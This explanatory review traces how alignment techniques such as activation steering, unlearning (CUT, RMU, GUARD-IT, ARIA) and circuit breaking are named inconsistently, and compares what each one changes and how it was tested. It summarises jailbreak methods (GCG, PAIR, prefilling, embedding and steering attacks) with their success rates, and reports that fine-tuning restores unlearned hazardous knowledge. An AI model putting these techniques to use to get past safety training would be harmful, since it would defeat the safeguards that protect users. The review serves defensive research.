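# Inconsistent names for alignment techniques and what has actually been tested

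## What the techniques change in a model, and how names can mislead

Steering, editing, unlearning, circuit breaking and representation engineering are techniques for changing how a language model behaves after its main training. Developers use them to make a model more honest, correct an outdated fact, suppress private data that the model memorised, or stop it from helping with weapons. A procedure may have two or three names, or share its name with a quite different procedure. This can lead people to misapply test results. For example, a reader who learns that one "unlearning" method withstood an attack may expect the same of another, even if the two have little in common besides the name.

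### Weights, activations and fine-tuning

A language model computes how likely each possible next word is for a given text. It does this using a large set of stored numbers, called weights, arranged in layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, combines them with its weights and passes the results, called activations, to the next layer. The activations depend on the text, while the weights are the same for every text.

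A toy model has a single layer and two weights, 1 and 2. It turns a sentence into two numbers, multiplies each by its weight and adds the products. A sentence that enters as (3, 1) gives the activation 1×3 + 2×1 = 5. Suppose a developer wants that activation to be 4. The developer could lower the second weight from 2 to 1, which gives 1×3 + 1×1 = 4, or leave both weights alone and subtract 1 from the activation whenever the model runs. A test that contained only this sentence would score the two changes alike. But on a sentence that enters as (1, 3), the original model computes 7, the model with the new weight computes 4, and the model with the subtraction computes 6.

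In a real model, the new weights come from fine-tuning rather than being picked by hand. Fine-tuning trains the finished model a little further on a smaller set of texts, in many small steps that each adjust the weights to bring the model closer to a stated goal. A variant called LoRA needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones, called an "adapter", to work alongside them. The adapter also counts as a change to the weights, because it stays in place for every text the model reads afterwards.

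### What the five names usually mean

Activation steering applies the subtraction from the toy example on a larger scale. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) defines it as injecting steering vectors into a model's activations while the model runs, without changing the stored weights. In the simplest form, the new activation is h + αv, where h is the old activation, v is the steering vector and α is a number that sets the strength.

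Model editing usually means changing one fact encoded in the weights, such as who holds an office, and ideally nothing else. The same taxonomy distinguishes editing, which corrects or inserts something, from unlearning, which removes something. However, *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods, uses the label "Activation-Space Editing and Unlearning" for interventions on activations rather than weights, and recommends them where a lasting change would be undesirable.

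*Model Unlearning Objectives Vary for Distinct Language Functions* (2026) defines unlearning as interventions after training that aim to remove specific knowledge, capabilities or behaviours. Most work on unlearning fine-tunes the model's weights with two collections of text, a forget set where behaviour should change and a retain set where it should not. Researchers disagree about how much the term should cover.

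*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) introduced circuit breaking, which is meant to interrupt a model's internal processing once it starts on a harmful answer. The paper's main technique, representation rerouting, trains a LoRA adapter until the model's activations on harmful text point in a direction unrelated to the original one. The model's output is then of little use to an attacker, regardless of how the attacker got it to start answering.

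Representation engineering is the broadest of the five. Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2025), in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models*, use the term for any technique that manipulates a model's representations to control its behaviour with regard to some concept. In one of their examples, the developer records activations while the model follows instructions to be honest, and again while it follows instructions to lie. The difference between the two gives a direction for honesty, which then guides the training of a LoRA adapter. The developer could also have added the direction to the activations at run time. Some people call the whole field "activation steering", but Wehner and colleagues preferred the wider term because changing the weights can also control representations.

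### Mechanism, aim and image

These names describe different kinds of things. "Steering" describes a mechanism, which is pushing the model's activations. "Unlearning" describes an aim without specifying the mechanism, and "circuit breaking" is an image borrowed from electrical engineering. A single intervention can therefore fit all three kinds of name.

GUARD-IT, a method that Turani, Parraga and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Machine Unlearning via Gated Activation Redirection*, introduced, is a clear case. A preparation step sorts the forget set into clusters by topic and records the model's average activation for each cluster at one fairly early layer. When a query arrives, a small separate program compares it with the clusters. If nothing is similar enough, the model runs as usual. Otherwise GUARD-IT builds a vector v from the matching averages, strips out whatever v shares with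 the retain set, and replaces the activation h by

h′ = (h − αv) · ‖h‖ / ‖h − αv‖.

The fraction restores the original length, so that only the direction changes. The method works by activation steering, and Turani and colleagues describe it that way. Its aim is unlearning, the word they chose for the title, but they acknowledge that "the forgotten content stays in the parameters". The method suits models that a company serves without releasing the weights. Anyone with the weights could run the model without the gate.

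ARIA, from Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Unlearning via Sparse Autoencoder*, is also called "unlearning" and leaves the weights frozen, but it works differently. A sparse autoencoder, an auxiliary network that rewrites activations as a long list of mostly inactive features, supplies the input for a simple classifier. The classifier estimates whether the text being generated has strayed into the forbidden topic. If its score passes a threshold, ARIA intervenes, which in practice, according to a footnote, means replacing the response with "I don't know." Li and colleagues prove that the expected leakage of forbidden knowledge is at most the classifier's miss rate times the largest possible leakage, assuming the intervention itself leaks nothing. This is a guarantee about detection, and it would apply equally to a filter that nobody would call unlearning.

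Turani and colleagues tested something close to ARIA's intervention as a control. They kept GUARD-IT's gate but replaced its change to the activations with an instruction in the prompt to refuse. On a forgetting score where higher means more forgotten, the control scored 0.13 and 0.14 on two versions of the task, against 0.68 and 0.63 for GUARD-IT. The score depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which an instruction to refuse barely changes. They concluded that the control was a guardrail and that GUARD-IT was unlearning. The comparison does not apply exactly to ARIA, which overrides the response instead of asking the model to decline. But ARIA was published as unlearning within four months of a paper that concluded a similar gated refusal did not count as unlearning.

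Representation rerouting is also linked to several names. Zou and colleagues call it circuit breaking, use a training procedure from representation engineering, and present it as an extension of RMU, which they describe as an unlearning method.

### Jingle and jangle fallacies

Educational measurement has had names for both kinds of mistake for about a century. According to *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities* (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024), Edward Thorndike described the jingle fallacy in 1904, which is taking distinct phenomena for the same thing because they share a name. Truman Kelley added the jangle fallacy in 1927, which is taking one phenomenon for several because it has several names, with "intelligence" and "achievement" as the example. Kelley worried that schools and researchers might treat two tests as measures of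 different things merely because their labels differed.

Self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour for the sake of longer-term goals, is an example of a jingle, where one name is used for different things. Psychologists measure it with questionnaires and with timed laboratory tasks. In *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery*, Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues (2019) gave 522 people 22 questionnaires and 37 tasks, some of them on other traits for comparison. Scores on one kind of measure could not predict scores on the other. The questionnaires predicted real-life outcomes moderately well and the tasks hardly at all, so a laboratory finding about "self-regulation" is weak evidence about what a questionnaire of the same name measures. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* cites an earlier meta-analysis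 of 282 samples that also found weak correlations between self-reports and tasks of this sort, from −.02 to .18.

The standard example of the jangle fallacy is "grit", meaning perseverance and steady interest in long-term goals, which became popular as a predictor of success at school. *New wine in an old bottle?* (Schmidt, Lechner and Danner, 2020) reports that a meta-analysis had found a correlation of .84 between grit and conscientiousness, a personality trait that psychologists had measured for decades. But two names can overlap only in part, and it is then useful to find out which part, as the paper's own study of 1,244 people did. The perseverance half of grit was almost indistinguishable from one component of conscientiousness, while the half about steady interest seemed to measure something distinct.

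Jingles may be harder to catch than jangles. *Beyond redundancy* argues that psychologists have concentrated on jangles because standard statistics detect redundant measures fairly easily, and have neglected jingles, where a shared word hides a real difference. As a rough test, Hanfstingl and colleagues propose suspecting a jingle when studies with the same specification keep producing different results, and a jangle when studies with different specifications agree more than chance would allow. Nobody has yet built a working detector on this principle for psychology as a whole.

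Techniques for changing a model are easier to compare than self-regulation and grit, which are hidden traits that psychologists can only infer from answers and reaction times. A technique is a written procedure, often with public code, so researchers can check directly whether two techniques do the same thing. They still can't directly see whether a technique has removed knowledge from the model or whether the test just fails to detect it.

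### Lipton and Steinhardt on the misuse of language

Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship* for a debate workshop at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences. They listed misuse of language among four habits that weaken papers in the field, and distinguished three forms of it.

Suggestive definitions are new technical terms whose everyday meanings carry connotations nobody has argued for. Lipton and Steinhardt's examples include "curiosity" and "fear" for training techniques, "thought vectors" for a model component and "reading comprehension" for a task. They say that once such a term has a technical meaning, later papers confuse readers whether they keep it or replace it. "Unlearning" and "circuit breaker" both fit the description, though Lipton and Steinhardt were writing too early to discuss language-model unlearning or circuit breakers.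 "Unlearning" suggests that what was learned is gone. "Circuit breaker" suggests a separate device that trips when something goes wrong, whereas representation rerouting changes the weights once, in advance, and installs no such device.

Overloading is the loose use of a term that has a precise meaning. "Deconvolution" used to mean reversing a mathematical operation called convolution, but deep-learning papers now use it for a different operation that does not reverse anything. Lipton and Steinhardt thought overloading could hide a lack of progress, since a field can redefine an unsolved problem as an easier one and then report success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026) make much the same complaint about "machine unlearning" in *Position*.

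The third form is the suitcase word, Marvin Minsky's name for a word that packs several meanings together. "Interpretability" is one, because papers that seem to discuss the same topic under that name may have different goals. Lipton and Steinhardt considered such words useful in everyday speech and as names for a shared ambition, but harmful in technical arguments.

This evidence is suggestive at best. Lipton and Steinhardt picked their examples by hand, several from their own papers, counted nothing, and labelled their belief that the habits were spreading as speculation. They also took seriously the objection that a fast, untidy field may learn more quickly than a careful one. Their scheme covers only half of the present problem because it leaves out cases where one method has two names. All three of its forms concern a word that means or promises too much, which leads to jingles.

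### Five questions for telling interventions apart

When a name may mislead, readers can identify what was done and tested in most cases by asking five questions: what does the intervention change, when does it act, how did its designers compute the change, what data did they use, and what test did it pass? The first four answers identify the intervention, so if two methods share them, a test of one is also a test of the other, whatever they are called. The more those answers differ, the less readers can infer about one method from a result for the other, even if both have the same name.

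| | ARIA | GUARD-IT | Representation rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name its designers gave it | Test-time unlearning | Inference-time unlearning, by steering | Circuit breaking |
| What changes | The response | Activations at one layer | Weights, through a LoRA adapter |
| When | During use, if a classifier fires | During use, if the query resembles the forget set | Once, before use |
| How the change is computed | Classifier on autoencoder features; fixed reply | Average activations per topic; no training | Fine-tuning that penalises similarity to the old activations |
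| On what data | General text, forget set, retain set | Forget set, retain set | Harmful texts, retain set |
| Main tests | Forgetting benchmarks; attempts to recover the knowledge through the weights or the decoding | Forgetting benchmarks; jailbreaks; compression of the weights | Attacks that try to elicit harmful answers, some of them on the activations |

ARIA and GUARD-IT share a technique name, act at the same stage and use some of the same benchmarks, but ARIA replaces the model's answer, while GUARD-IT changes the computation that produces it. Representation rerouting has a different name from GUARD-IT, but both work by redirecting the model's activations. GUARD-IT does this only for the duration of a query, while representation rerouting makes the change permanent.

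## The paper record on circuit breaking and RMU

A 2023 workshop paper used the name "circuit breaking" for a method that does not change a model's weights. Zou and colleagues adopted the name for their later method, representation rerouting, only when they revised their paper in 2024. Their method builds on RMU, which its designers had simplified and renamed a few months before that revision. At least one later paper treats the old and new RMU algorithms as the same.

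### Cutting connections in GPT-2

In *Circuit Breaking*, Li, Davies and Nadeau (2023) tried to stop a language model from producing toxic text by finding and removing internal connections that the toxic behaviour depended on. The title is fairly literal, since in interpretability research a circuit is the part of a model's computation that is responsible for a particular behaviour.

Li, Davies and Nadeau worked on GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. They represented it as a network of 158 nodes, made up of the input, the output and 156 components in between. Each component normally receives the sum of the earlier components' outputs. They treated every term in that sum as a separate connection, or edge, which gave 11,611 edges. Cutting, or "ablating", an edge removes one component's contribution from what one later component receives, while the other later components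 still receive it.

There are far too many combinations of cuts to try them all, so they made the cuts adjustable. Each edge had a number w between 0 and 1, and the receiving component read

w · v + (1 − w) · μ,

where v is the value that the sending component computed and μ is a substitute, either zero or the sender's average value. At w = 1 the edge works normally, and at w = 0 it is cut. If v is 8, μ is 0 and w is 0.25, the receiver reads 2. Training began with every w at 1 and adjusted them towards three goals: predicting ordinary web text well, predicting toxic text badly, and cutting few edges. The third goal gained weight as training went on. At the end, a threshold turned each w into 0 or 1. GPT-2's own weights stayed as they were.

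The toxic examples were comments from a 4chan message board that an automated scorer had rated above 0.9 out of 1. When zero replaced the value carried by each cut edge, training produced 12 cuts. The average toxicity of the model's continuations of toxic prompts fell from 0.453 to 0.328. On the prompts that had drawn the most toxic continuations, it fell from 0.944 to 0.567. The model's error in predicting ordinary text rose only slightly, from 4.264 to 4.280. A second run used averages instead of zero, cut 84 edges and lowered the average toxicity on toxic prompts to 0.280.

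Fine-tuning towards the same two text goals reduced toxicity much further than edge ablation did, to 0.009, but it damaged the model's ability to continue sensibly when harmless text followed toxic text. The error on this task rose from 4.617 to 7.402 after fine-tuning, but only to 4.623 after the 12 cuts. The reported tests used toxic prompts and did not include attacks designed to get around the cuts.

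Li, Davies and Nadeau have several names for this one method. They use "circuit breaking" in the title, call the procedure "targeted edge ablation", and describe their work as model editing, although it changes no stored facts or weights.

### Representation rerouting step by step

In June 2024, Zou and colleagues posted the first version of their paper as *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Short Circuiting*. Unlike edge ablation, representation rerouting does not involve searching for a circuit.

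The procedure needs two sets of texts, a set to act on and a retain set. For the first, Zou and colleagues had an uncensored language model write short harmful requests and answers to them. They discarded anything that closely resembled the harmful requests in HarmBench, which they planned to use for testing. The retain set held ordinary conversations and requests that sound dangerous but are harmless.

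"Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers" treats two models, one of which, Llama-3, already refused many harmful requests. To avoid weakening those refusals, the paper removes the requests from the harmful set and keeps only the answers, so that training acts on the model's state after its refusals have failed. It also adds examples of refusals to the retain set.

Next, they froze the original model and attached LoRA adapters to a copy, in every layer up to the twentieth. Both models then read the same texts, and the training compared their activations at layers 10 and 20. Let h be an activation in the original and h′ the corresponding one in the copy. On harmful text, training minimises the rerouting loss,

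ReLU(cos(h, h′)).

The cosine between two activations is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. ReLU turns negative numbers into 0, so training stops pushing the activations apart once they are at right angles. On the retain set, training minimises the retain loss, ‖h − h′‖, the distance between the two activations. This keeps the copy close to the original wherever its behaviour should not change.

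Each training step adds the two losses together, with weights that shift over the run. The run had 150 steps of 16 examples each and took about 20 minutes on one GPU. The copy with its adapters is the finished model. When it starts to give a harmful answer, the text usually breaks down into nonsense.

### From short circuiting to circuit breakers

The published version appeared at the NeurIPS conference as *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*. The old and new names are close to opposites in electrical engineering, where a circuit breaker protects against faults such as short circuits. The published text still likens the process to short-circuiting, and the symbols for the harmful data and its loss still have a subscript s, which probably stood for "short circuit".

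The published version also swaps the two loss schedules given in the first version's training algorithm. It gives the rerouting loss a weight of α(1 − t/2T) and the retain loss a weight of α · t/2T, where t is the current step, T is the total number of steps and α is a constant. For Llama-3, α was 10, so the rerouting weight falls from 10 to 5 while the retain weight rises from 0 to 5.

This was probably a correction to the write-up, not a new method. An appendix in both versions describes the rerouting loss as starting large and then shrinking, which contradicts the June algorithm. Zou and colleagues also report the same average improvements in both versions. Still, anyone who reimplemented the method from the June algorithm would have run a different training procedure under the same name.

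Zou and colleagues made a bigger change to what "circuit breaking" covers. The first version described a family of techniques that "remap" the activations behind harmful outputs, and the published version describes techniques that "monitor or remap" them. The monitoring technique, which they added in the revision, is a harmfulness probe, a small classifier trained on the same two sets of texts. It checks the model's activations at every word the model generates. If it flags a word, the system stops the model and replaces the answer with a refusal.

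Zou and colleagues compared the probes with representation rerouting in five settings, after tuning the probes to refuse about as many harmless requests as the rerouted models did. On Mistral, attacks and plain harmful requests succeeded 80.6% of the time on average with neither defence, 19.0% with the simpler of two probes, 14.3% with the more complex one and 11.2% with rerouting. On Llama-3 the figures were 32.6%, 9.0%, 6.8% and 3.1%, in the same order. The test favoured the probes, because the attackers did not know about them or optimise against them.

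The published paper uses the name "circuit breaking" for both rerouting, which retrains the model, and a probe, which leaves the model unchanged. The probe is much more like an electrical circuit breaker than rerouting is. It also has much the same design as ARIA, whose designers call their method unlearning.

The revision also added a sentence claiming that attempts to remove harmful circuits with "bottom-up" interpretability, which starts from a model's individual components, "have proven insufficient". Its only citation is to Li, Davies and Nadeau, whom the first version did not cite. Xander Davies is in the published acknowledgements but not in the June list, so it seems likely that his feedback prompted the addition. The new sentence does not mention that the cited work had already used the term "circuit breaking", so a reader would have to notice this from the title in the reference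 list.

There is little evidence that edge ablation is "insufficient". The 12 cuts left much of GPT-2's toxicity in place, which gives the judgement some support. But Zou and colleagues did not use edge ablation as a baseline, and the two papers measured different things on different models. Neither paper shows how well edge ablation would work against a jailbreak.

Zou and colleagues also changed some figures for AI agents, which they had tested by forcing the model to begin its answer with a harmful action. The success rate with no defence went from 87% in the first version to 82% in the published one, and the rate with a safety instruction in the prompt went from 81% to 78%. The rate with rerouting stayed at 14%. The text still reports reductions of 84% and 83%, which match the older figures.

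### What the 2024 robustness figures measured

The main results came from Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small models with public weights. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with under some of the attacks, and the average over all ten settings. R2D2, in the second column of figures, is a version of Mistral that other researchers had trained against the GCG attack.

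| | Mistral | Mistral, R2D2 | Mistral with rerouting | Llama-3 | Llama-3 with rerouting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 57.8 | 16.5 | 4.9 | 12.4 | 1.2 |
| GCG (a program searches for a string to append) | 88.7 | 7.8 | 11.2 | 44.5 | 2.5 |
| PAIR (another language model rewrites the request) | 69.5 | 59.9 | 23.3 | 18.7 | 7.5 |
| Prefilling (the attacker writes the start of the answer) | 95.0 | 46.9 | 4.9 | 84.9 | 3.3 |
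| Input embedding (the attacker optimises the numbers that represent the words) | 92.1 | 46.3 | 15.7 | 80.4 | 9.6 |
| RepE attack (the attacker steers the activations) | 73.7 | 30.7 | 6.2 | 91.2 | 8.7 |
| Average of ten settings | 76.7 | 31.7 | 9.8 | 38.1 | 3.8 |

R2D2 did better than rerouting against GCG, the attack it had trained on, but much worse against the other attacks. The main argument for rerouting in 2024 was that it lowered compliance by 87% on Mistral and 90% on Llama-3 without training on any of the attacks. Scores on standard tests of ability hardly fell, but refusals of harmless requests from real users rose from 2.2% to 6.2% on Llama-3.

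The protection depended on the subject of the training texts. When Zou and colleagues trained a version of Llama-3 on cybercrime alone, attacks succeeded 4.4% of the time on cybercrime and 80.1% on misinformation. They also limited their claims to single-turn conversations. The results come from testing two small models against the attacks of the time, and provide little evidence about how a larger model would fare against an attacker who adapts over a long exchange.

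The name "RepE attack" in the table is confusing because RepE is short for representation engineering, which Zou and colleagues say their defence is also based on. The two methods act on different parts of the model. The attack adds a direction to the activations while the model runs, which makes it activation steering, whereas the defence trains an adapter in advance.

### WMDP and the method called CUT

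*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced a test of hazardous knowledge and RMU, a method for lowering a model's score on that test. The test consists of four-option multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry, so a model that guesses scores about 25%. Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions at a cost of more than $200,000.

Publishing questions about how to build a weapon would be dangerous, so the public questions cover knowledge that leads up to the dangerous kind, is close to it or is one component of it. To check that these questions work as a proxy, Li, Pan and colleagues held back 122 biology questions they considered too sensitive to release. Models scored about the same on those as on the public biology questions, both before and after unlearning. The researchers also caution that a high score does not prove a model is dangerous,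 because building a weapon takes more than knowing separate facts.

In the first version of the paper, the method was called CUT, for Contrastive Unlearn Tuning. It began with a list of topics, such as "bioterrorism" and "penetration testing". For each topic, the original model read two short prompts, one telling it that it was a novice on the topic and the other that it was an expert. Subtracting the expert activation from the novice one gave a vector v, which was supposed to represent not knowing about the topic. CUT then fine-tuned the model on hazardous texts to minimise

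‖h′ − (h + c · v)‖²,

where h is the original activation, h′ is the new one and c is a constant that Li, Pan and colleagues set to 50. A retain loss kept the activations on Wikipedia text close to the original.

The target, h + c · v, is the activation that steering produces by adding the vector v with strength c. CUT trained the weights so that the model would produce a similar activation without steering at run time. Its designers called this unlearning, but they could reasonably have called it representation engineering, which they cite as the inspiration, or steering built into the weights. The AI Safety Newsletter's *Measuring and Reducing Hazardous Knowledge in LLMs* describes CUT more plainly as retraining models to behave like novices.

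On Zephyr-7B, a small model with public weights, CUT lowered accuracy on the biology questions from 65.5% to 29.3% and on the cybersecurity questions from 42.9% to 24.9%. Accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. The loss was concentrated in neighbouring subjects such as virology, where accuracy fell from 52.4% to 22.9%, below chance. Li, Pan and colleagues left chemistry out of the unlearning because they were unsure the benefit would justify the loss of general ability.

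Li, Pan and colleagues also tried to recover the knowledge. Simple classifiers trained on the model's activations picked the right answers only slightly more often than chance. The GCG attack broke the original version of a larger model in fewer than 50 steps but got only gibberish from the RMU-treated version after 2,500. This test used just two prompts. Fine-tuning on cybersecurity texts did restore the model's score on the cybersecurity questions, so they recommended RMU for models that a company serves without releasing the weights.

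### From CUT to RMU

A note of 23 April 2024 in the instructions for the paper's code, which Ecosyste.ms reproduces, announces a simpler method with similar performance. It refers to the method as "RMU (previously CUT)". The simplification removed the topics, the prompts and the vectors computed from them. In their place RMU has a single direction u, chosen at random and then fixed, and the loss on hazardous text becomes

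‖h′ − c · u‖².

RMU's target no longer includes the original activation h. CUT shifted each activation by a set amount in a direction meant to represent ignorance, whereas RMU sends every activation on hazardous text to the same arbitrary point. If the two perform about equally well, the direction probably mattered less than CUT's designers had thought. CUT's large constant may help explain this, because a shift of 50 times the difference between two prompts' activations could easily outweigh the original activation. The result would then be unlike the model's usual activations, whatever the direction meant.

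Renaming the method was therefore reasonable, since the algorithm had changed and no longer used the contrast that the old name referred to. But "previously CUT" suggests that only the name had changed, and at least one later paper, *Exploration Hacking* (2026), treats the two as the same method, describing WMDP's unlearning method as "CUT (also known as RMU)". The mistake does no visible harm there, because the sentence only gives background on the benchmark. It would matter to someone who wanted to know whether a model had been modified using a steering vector with a real meaning.

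The reported tests also involve different versions of the method and the benchmark. According to their captions, two figures in the revised paper show results from the method in the initial release, so part of the paper's evidence is about CUT rather than RMU. The first version of the benchmark had 4,157 questions, and the conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) has 3,668, so a score "on WMDP" can refer to either set. The Center for AI Safety's web page for general readers, also titled *The WMDP Benchmark*, still describes CUT and the larger set.

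### The three losses compared

A small example shows how much the methods differ. Suppose that an activation consists of two numbers and that the original model produces (3, 4) on a hazardous text. CUT shifts this by (1, −1), so its target is (4, 3), while RMU's random target is (10, 0). Representation rerouting has no target point and only requires the new activation to have a cosine of 0 or less with the original. The table scores four possible new activations under each method, and a zero means that the activation meets that method's objective.

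| New activation | Distance from CUT's target | Distance from RMU's target | Cosine with the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4), unchanged | 1.4 | 8.1 | 1 |
| (4, 3) | 0 | 6.7 | 0.96 |
| (10, 0) | 6.7 | 0 | 0.6 |
| (4, −3) | 6 | 6.7 | 0 |

The activation (4, −3) is at right angles to the original, (3, 4), because 3×4 + 4×(−3) = 0. Rerouting is then complete, but the activation is still 6.7 away from RMU's target, (10, 0). An activation at that target has a cosine of 30 ÷ (10 × 5) = 0.6 with the original, so rerouting would keep changing it. Length doesn't affect rerouting, so (400, −300) would satisfy it as well as (4, −3).

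A two-dimensional example makes RMU's target look less compatible with rerouting than it is. Real activations consist of thousands of numbers, and in a space that large a random direction is almost certain to be nearly at right angles to any given activation. A model that fully met RMU's target would therefore come close to satisfying rerouting as well. But a model could satisfy rerouting without coming close to RMU's target, because very few of the activations at right angles to the original are near that target.

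Zou and colleagues present rerouting as an extension of RMU and list RMU's loss as one form the rerouting loss can take. By that account, RMU is a kind of circuit breaking, although its designers call it unlearning. They preferred the cosine loss because RMU's constant needs a lot of tuning, and they report that RMU's loss failed to train at all on Llama-3. In describing that trial, they mention a random vector of length 1 but not the large constant, so it is unclear how closely their version matched RMU.

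The researchers also tested the two methods differently. Li, Pan and colleagues mainly measured whether a model could still answer multiple-choice questions about biology and cybersecurity correctly. Zou and colleagues measured whether it would write out a harmful answer under attack. A model could look safe on the second test but not the first, for instance if it broke down whenever it began to explain something dangerous but could still pick the right answer from a list.

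## The paper record on steering and representation engineering

In 2023, four papers introduced ways to change a language model's behaviour by adding a vector to its activations, and each gave its method a different name. All four use the operation h + αv, but they differ in how they compute v and where and when they add it. One of the names, "representation engineering", also covers a method that trains the weights, and many researchers also use "steering" for prompting and fine-tuning.

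### Four ways to compute and add a vector

The term "steering vector" is older than these papers. *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models* (2022) used it for a vector that makes a frozen model produce one particular sentence. Each sentence needed its own search, which adjusted the vector in many small steps to make that sentence as probable as possible. In the 2023 papers, a steering vector stands for a general property, such as honesty, that should carry over to any text.

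*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) computes a steering vector by subtraction instead of searching for one. The method, activation addition (ActAdd), runs the model on two short prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the second set of activations from the first. It then multiplies the difference by a chosen strength and adds it at one layer, at the start of the user's prompt, to the residual stream, the running total that each layer takes as input and adds to. With a vector for weddings, more than 90% of GPT-2-XL's continuations mentioned weddings, compared with about 2% without it.

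In *Inference-Time Intervention*, Li, Patel and colleagues (2023) introduced ITI, a method for making models more truthful by shifting the output of attention heads, the parts of a layer that bring in information from other words. For each head, they trained a probe to tell true answers from false ones on TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. ITI shifts the output of the heads with the most accurate probes every time the model generates a word. The direction of the shift comes either from the probe's weights or from the difference between the average activations on true and false answers. Its size is a multiple of the standard deviation of the activations along that direction. ITI raised the truthfulness of Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of LLaMA, from 32.5% to 65.1%.

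*Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) appeared about eight months before some of the same researchers introduced circuit breakers. Its "reading vector" is the same for every input and comes from principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of differences between activations varies most. Its "contrast vector" is specific to each input and is the difference between the activations the model produces when it processes that input under two opposite prompts. The researchers found contrast vectors significantly stronger, but these need extra computation whenever someone uses the model. They call whatever changes the activations a "controller". People now often use "control vector" for a controller in the form of a vector.

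Contrastive activation addition (CAA) came last. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) used hundreds of multiple-choice questions, each with one answer that showed a behaviour and one that showed its opposite. The model processed each question twice, once with each answer letter at the end, and CAA averaged the differences between the activations at that letter to get a vector for the behaviour. On Llama 2 13B Chat, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction) raised the average probability of the corrigible answer from 0.57 to 0.83.

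The table applies the five questions from the first section to these methods and to LoRRA, the weight-training method from the 2023 representation engineering paper.

| Method | What changes | When | How the change is computed | On what data | First tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation addition | Residual stream at one layer | At the start of the user's prompt | Difference between two activations | One pair of short prompts | Topics on GPT-2-XL; later, toxicity and sentiment on OPT and LLaMA-3 |
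| ITI | Outputs of selected attention heads | At every generated word | Probe weights or difference of means, scaled by the standard deviation | Labelled true and false answers | TruthfulQA on LLaMA, Alpaca and Vicuna |
| Reading vector | Activations at chosen layers | During use | PCA on differences | Usually 5 to 128 texts | Honesty, power-seeking, emotion and other concepts |
| Contrast vector | Activations at chosen layers | During use, recomputed for each input | Difference between two runs of one input | The current input | As for the reading vector |
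| CAA | Residual stream at one layer | At every position after the user's prompt | Average of many differences | Multiple-choice questions with paired answers | Seven behaviours on Llama 2 Chat |
| LoRRA | Weights, through a LoRA adapter | Before use | Fine-tuning towards steered activations | General instructions, in three versions | As for the reading vector |

"Activation engineering" has no row because Turner and colleagues use it for the whole family of methods that modify activations while a model runs.

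### A worked example

Suppose a model reads two pairs of texts, each with an honest and a dishonest version. The honest texts give activations (8, 5) and (4, 8), and the dishonest ones give (1, 4) and (5, 1). The differences within the pairs are (7, 1) and (−1, 7), which average to (3, 4). This average is called a difference-of-means vector because it equals the average honest activation, (6, 6.5), minus the average dishonest one, (3, 2.5).

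A third text gives the activation (2, 1). The next table shows what each method would do to this activation at strength 1 if they all acted on the same part of the model at the same position.

| Method | Vector added | New activation |
|---|---|---|
| CAA | (3, 4) | (5, 5) |
| Activation addition, first pair only | (7, 1) | (9, 2) |
| Activation addition, second pair only | (−1, 7) | (1, 8) |
| ITI, difference-of-means version | (1.5, 2) | (3.5, 3) |
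| Reading vector | (0.6, 0.8) | (2.6, 1.8) |

ITI first scales (3, 4) to length 1, giving (0.6, 0.8). Along that direction, both honest activations lie at 8.8 and both dishonest ones at 3.8, so the standard deviation is 2.5. The shift is 2.5 × (0.6, 0.8) = (1.5, 2).

Zou and colleagues compute the reading vector by flipping the sign of every other difference and then applying PCA. Here, the flip leaves (−7, −1) and (−1, 7), which differ by (6, 8), so PCA gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). With only two pairs, this procedure always gives the same direction as the average difference. With more pairs, the two directions can differ.

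Researchers normally choose the strength by trial and error, which can remove some of these differences. ITI at a strength of 2 and the reading vector at a strength of 5 both produce (5, 5), as CAA does. But no strength can turn (7, 1) into (3, 4), so activation addition with a single pair gives a different result. If there were only one pair, CAA and activation addition would compute the same vector but add it at different positions.

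The contrast vector uses neither pair. If the third text gives (6, 2) under an instruction to be honest and (2, 3) under an instruction to lie, the contrast vector is (4, −1) and the new activation is (6, 0).

The same vector can have different effects depending on how it is applied. Besides adding a vector, Zou and colleagues consider "projection", which removes the part of an activation that lies along the vector. Projection with the honesty vector (3, 4) turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along that vector. A report that someone "controlled" a model with an honesty vector could refer to either operation.

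### New names for a difference of means

Later papers have given the difference of means more names. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *ASA*, wanted a model to call external tools, such as a search engine, when a task required them. They subtracted the average activation on requests that needed no tool from the average on requests that did, and called the result an "intent vector". ASA scales the vector to length 1, adds it when a probe predicts with high confidence that the request needs a tool, and subtracts it when the probe predicts with high confidence that it does not. It also combines this vector with a second one for the type of task. The method raised a combined score for correct tool use from 0.18 to 0.50 on a small Qwen model.

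"Persona vectors", a name from 2025, are differences of mean activations for character traits. One trait is sycophancy, for which Panickssery and colleagues had already computed a vector in 2023 using contrastive activation addition (CAA). The main difference is that persona vectors average the activations over the model's own answers, whereas CAA takes them at an answer letter.

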